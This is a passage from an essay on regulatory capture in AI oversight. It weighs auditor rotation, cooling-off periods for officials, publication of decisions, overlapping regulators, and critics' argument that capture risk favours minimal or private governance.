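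Rotation looks less useful on its own. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports, since an auditor known for being strict would have struggled to find the next client. In AI, perhaps only four or five firms could do the audits, and each would expect to get its old clients back before long. Rotation is more useful once auditors no longer depend on clients for work, because it then mainly brings in people who aren't used to a company's way of thinking.

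Restrictions on officials moving to AI companies should depend on the work they did at the agency. Someone who decided whether a developer could release its model might have to wait two years before joining that company or a direct competitor, while a researcher who developed public tests could join sooner. A long ban on everyone would make it even harder for an agency to recruit people who could earn several times as much elsewhere. The agency could offset this by paying people during the waiting period.

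Publication helps against almost every kind of pressure because it lets rivals, journalists and researchers look for mistakes. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study mostly doubted that publication alone would be enough. A list of meetings between officials and lobbyists, for example, shows who had access but not what they achieved. The most useful documents to publish may be the reasons for a decision, any technical staff advice that was overruled, and the auditor's account of what the company refused to provide. If the FAA had published its estimate of 15 more crashes, it would have had trouble keeping the 737 MAX in the air.

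Several overseers with overlapping duties can catch problems that one would miss. If two bodies each have a 30 percent chance of overlooking a serious problem, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both overlook it is 9 percent. But their mistakes will be related if both rely on the same company's data, hire from the same few laboratories or answer to the same president. A state attorney general, an EU regulator and a federal agency are less likely to make the same mistakes than two auditors hired by the same developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress's own auditors would review the verifiers' independence every year, which would add another check from outside the executive branch. However, overlap may also lead each overseer to assume that another one has checked.

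European standards committees need a different remedy because companies supply many of their members. Using public money to pay for independent experts' time and travel would help these committees more than a ban on job-switching.

### Does the risk of capture favour having no rules?

Some critics conclude that governments should regulate AI very little, or leave the work to private bodies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect people from AI may expose them to the subtler and longer-lasting danger of regulatory capture by the companies whose expertise lawmakers need. It argues that AI regulation is especially vulnerable because the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

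Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have shown surprisingly little interest in using regulation to keep out competitors. But a central AI regulator would also hear from teachers, doctors, lawyers, the media and other groups whose work AI threatens. These groups might push it to restrict useful products for reasons that have little to do with safety. For instance, a medical association could demand that only doctors use a diagnostic model and call the restriction a safety measure.

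The risk of capture is a good reason to limit what a regulator can do. A medical association would find it much harder to use a law against catastrophic risks to its members' advantage than a law that lets officials ban any AI system they consider harmful. The risk is a weaker reason to prefer private oversight, since private auditors falsified the reports in Gujarat.

Supporters of mandatory standards reply that doing nothing also serves powerful companies. If a model causes $10 billion of damage and no rule makes its developer pay, the victims bear the cost. Leading the Future's donors evidently think avoiding strict state laws is worth tens of millions of dollars. Companies also gain if the government waits, because rules become harder to impose once customers depend on their products. Companies can also warn of regulatory capture out of self-interest. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity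 of some of these accusations, and cite Andreessen Horowitz among the companies that have made them.

The risk of capture counts against some rules more than others. Mandatory approval gives officials a valuable favour to sell or withhold, so it needs the strongest protections. A duty to report the theft of a model gives companies much less to gain from capture, and it costs a small developer almost nothing until a theft happens. Paying auditors from a common fund would reduce the industry's influence, because developers now choose who examines them and often decide what the public can read.
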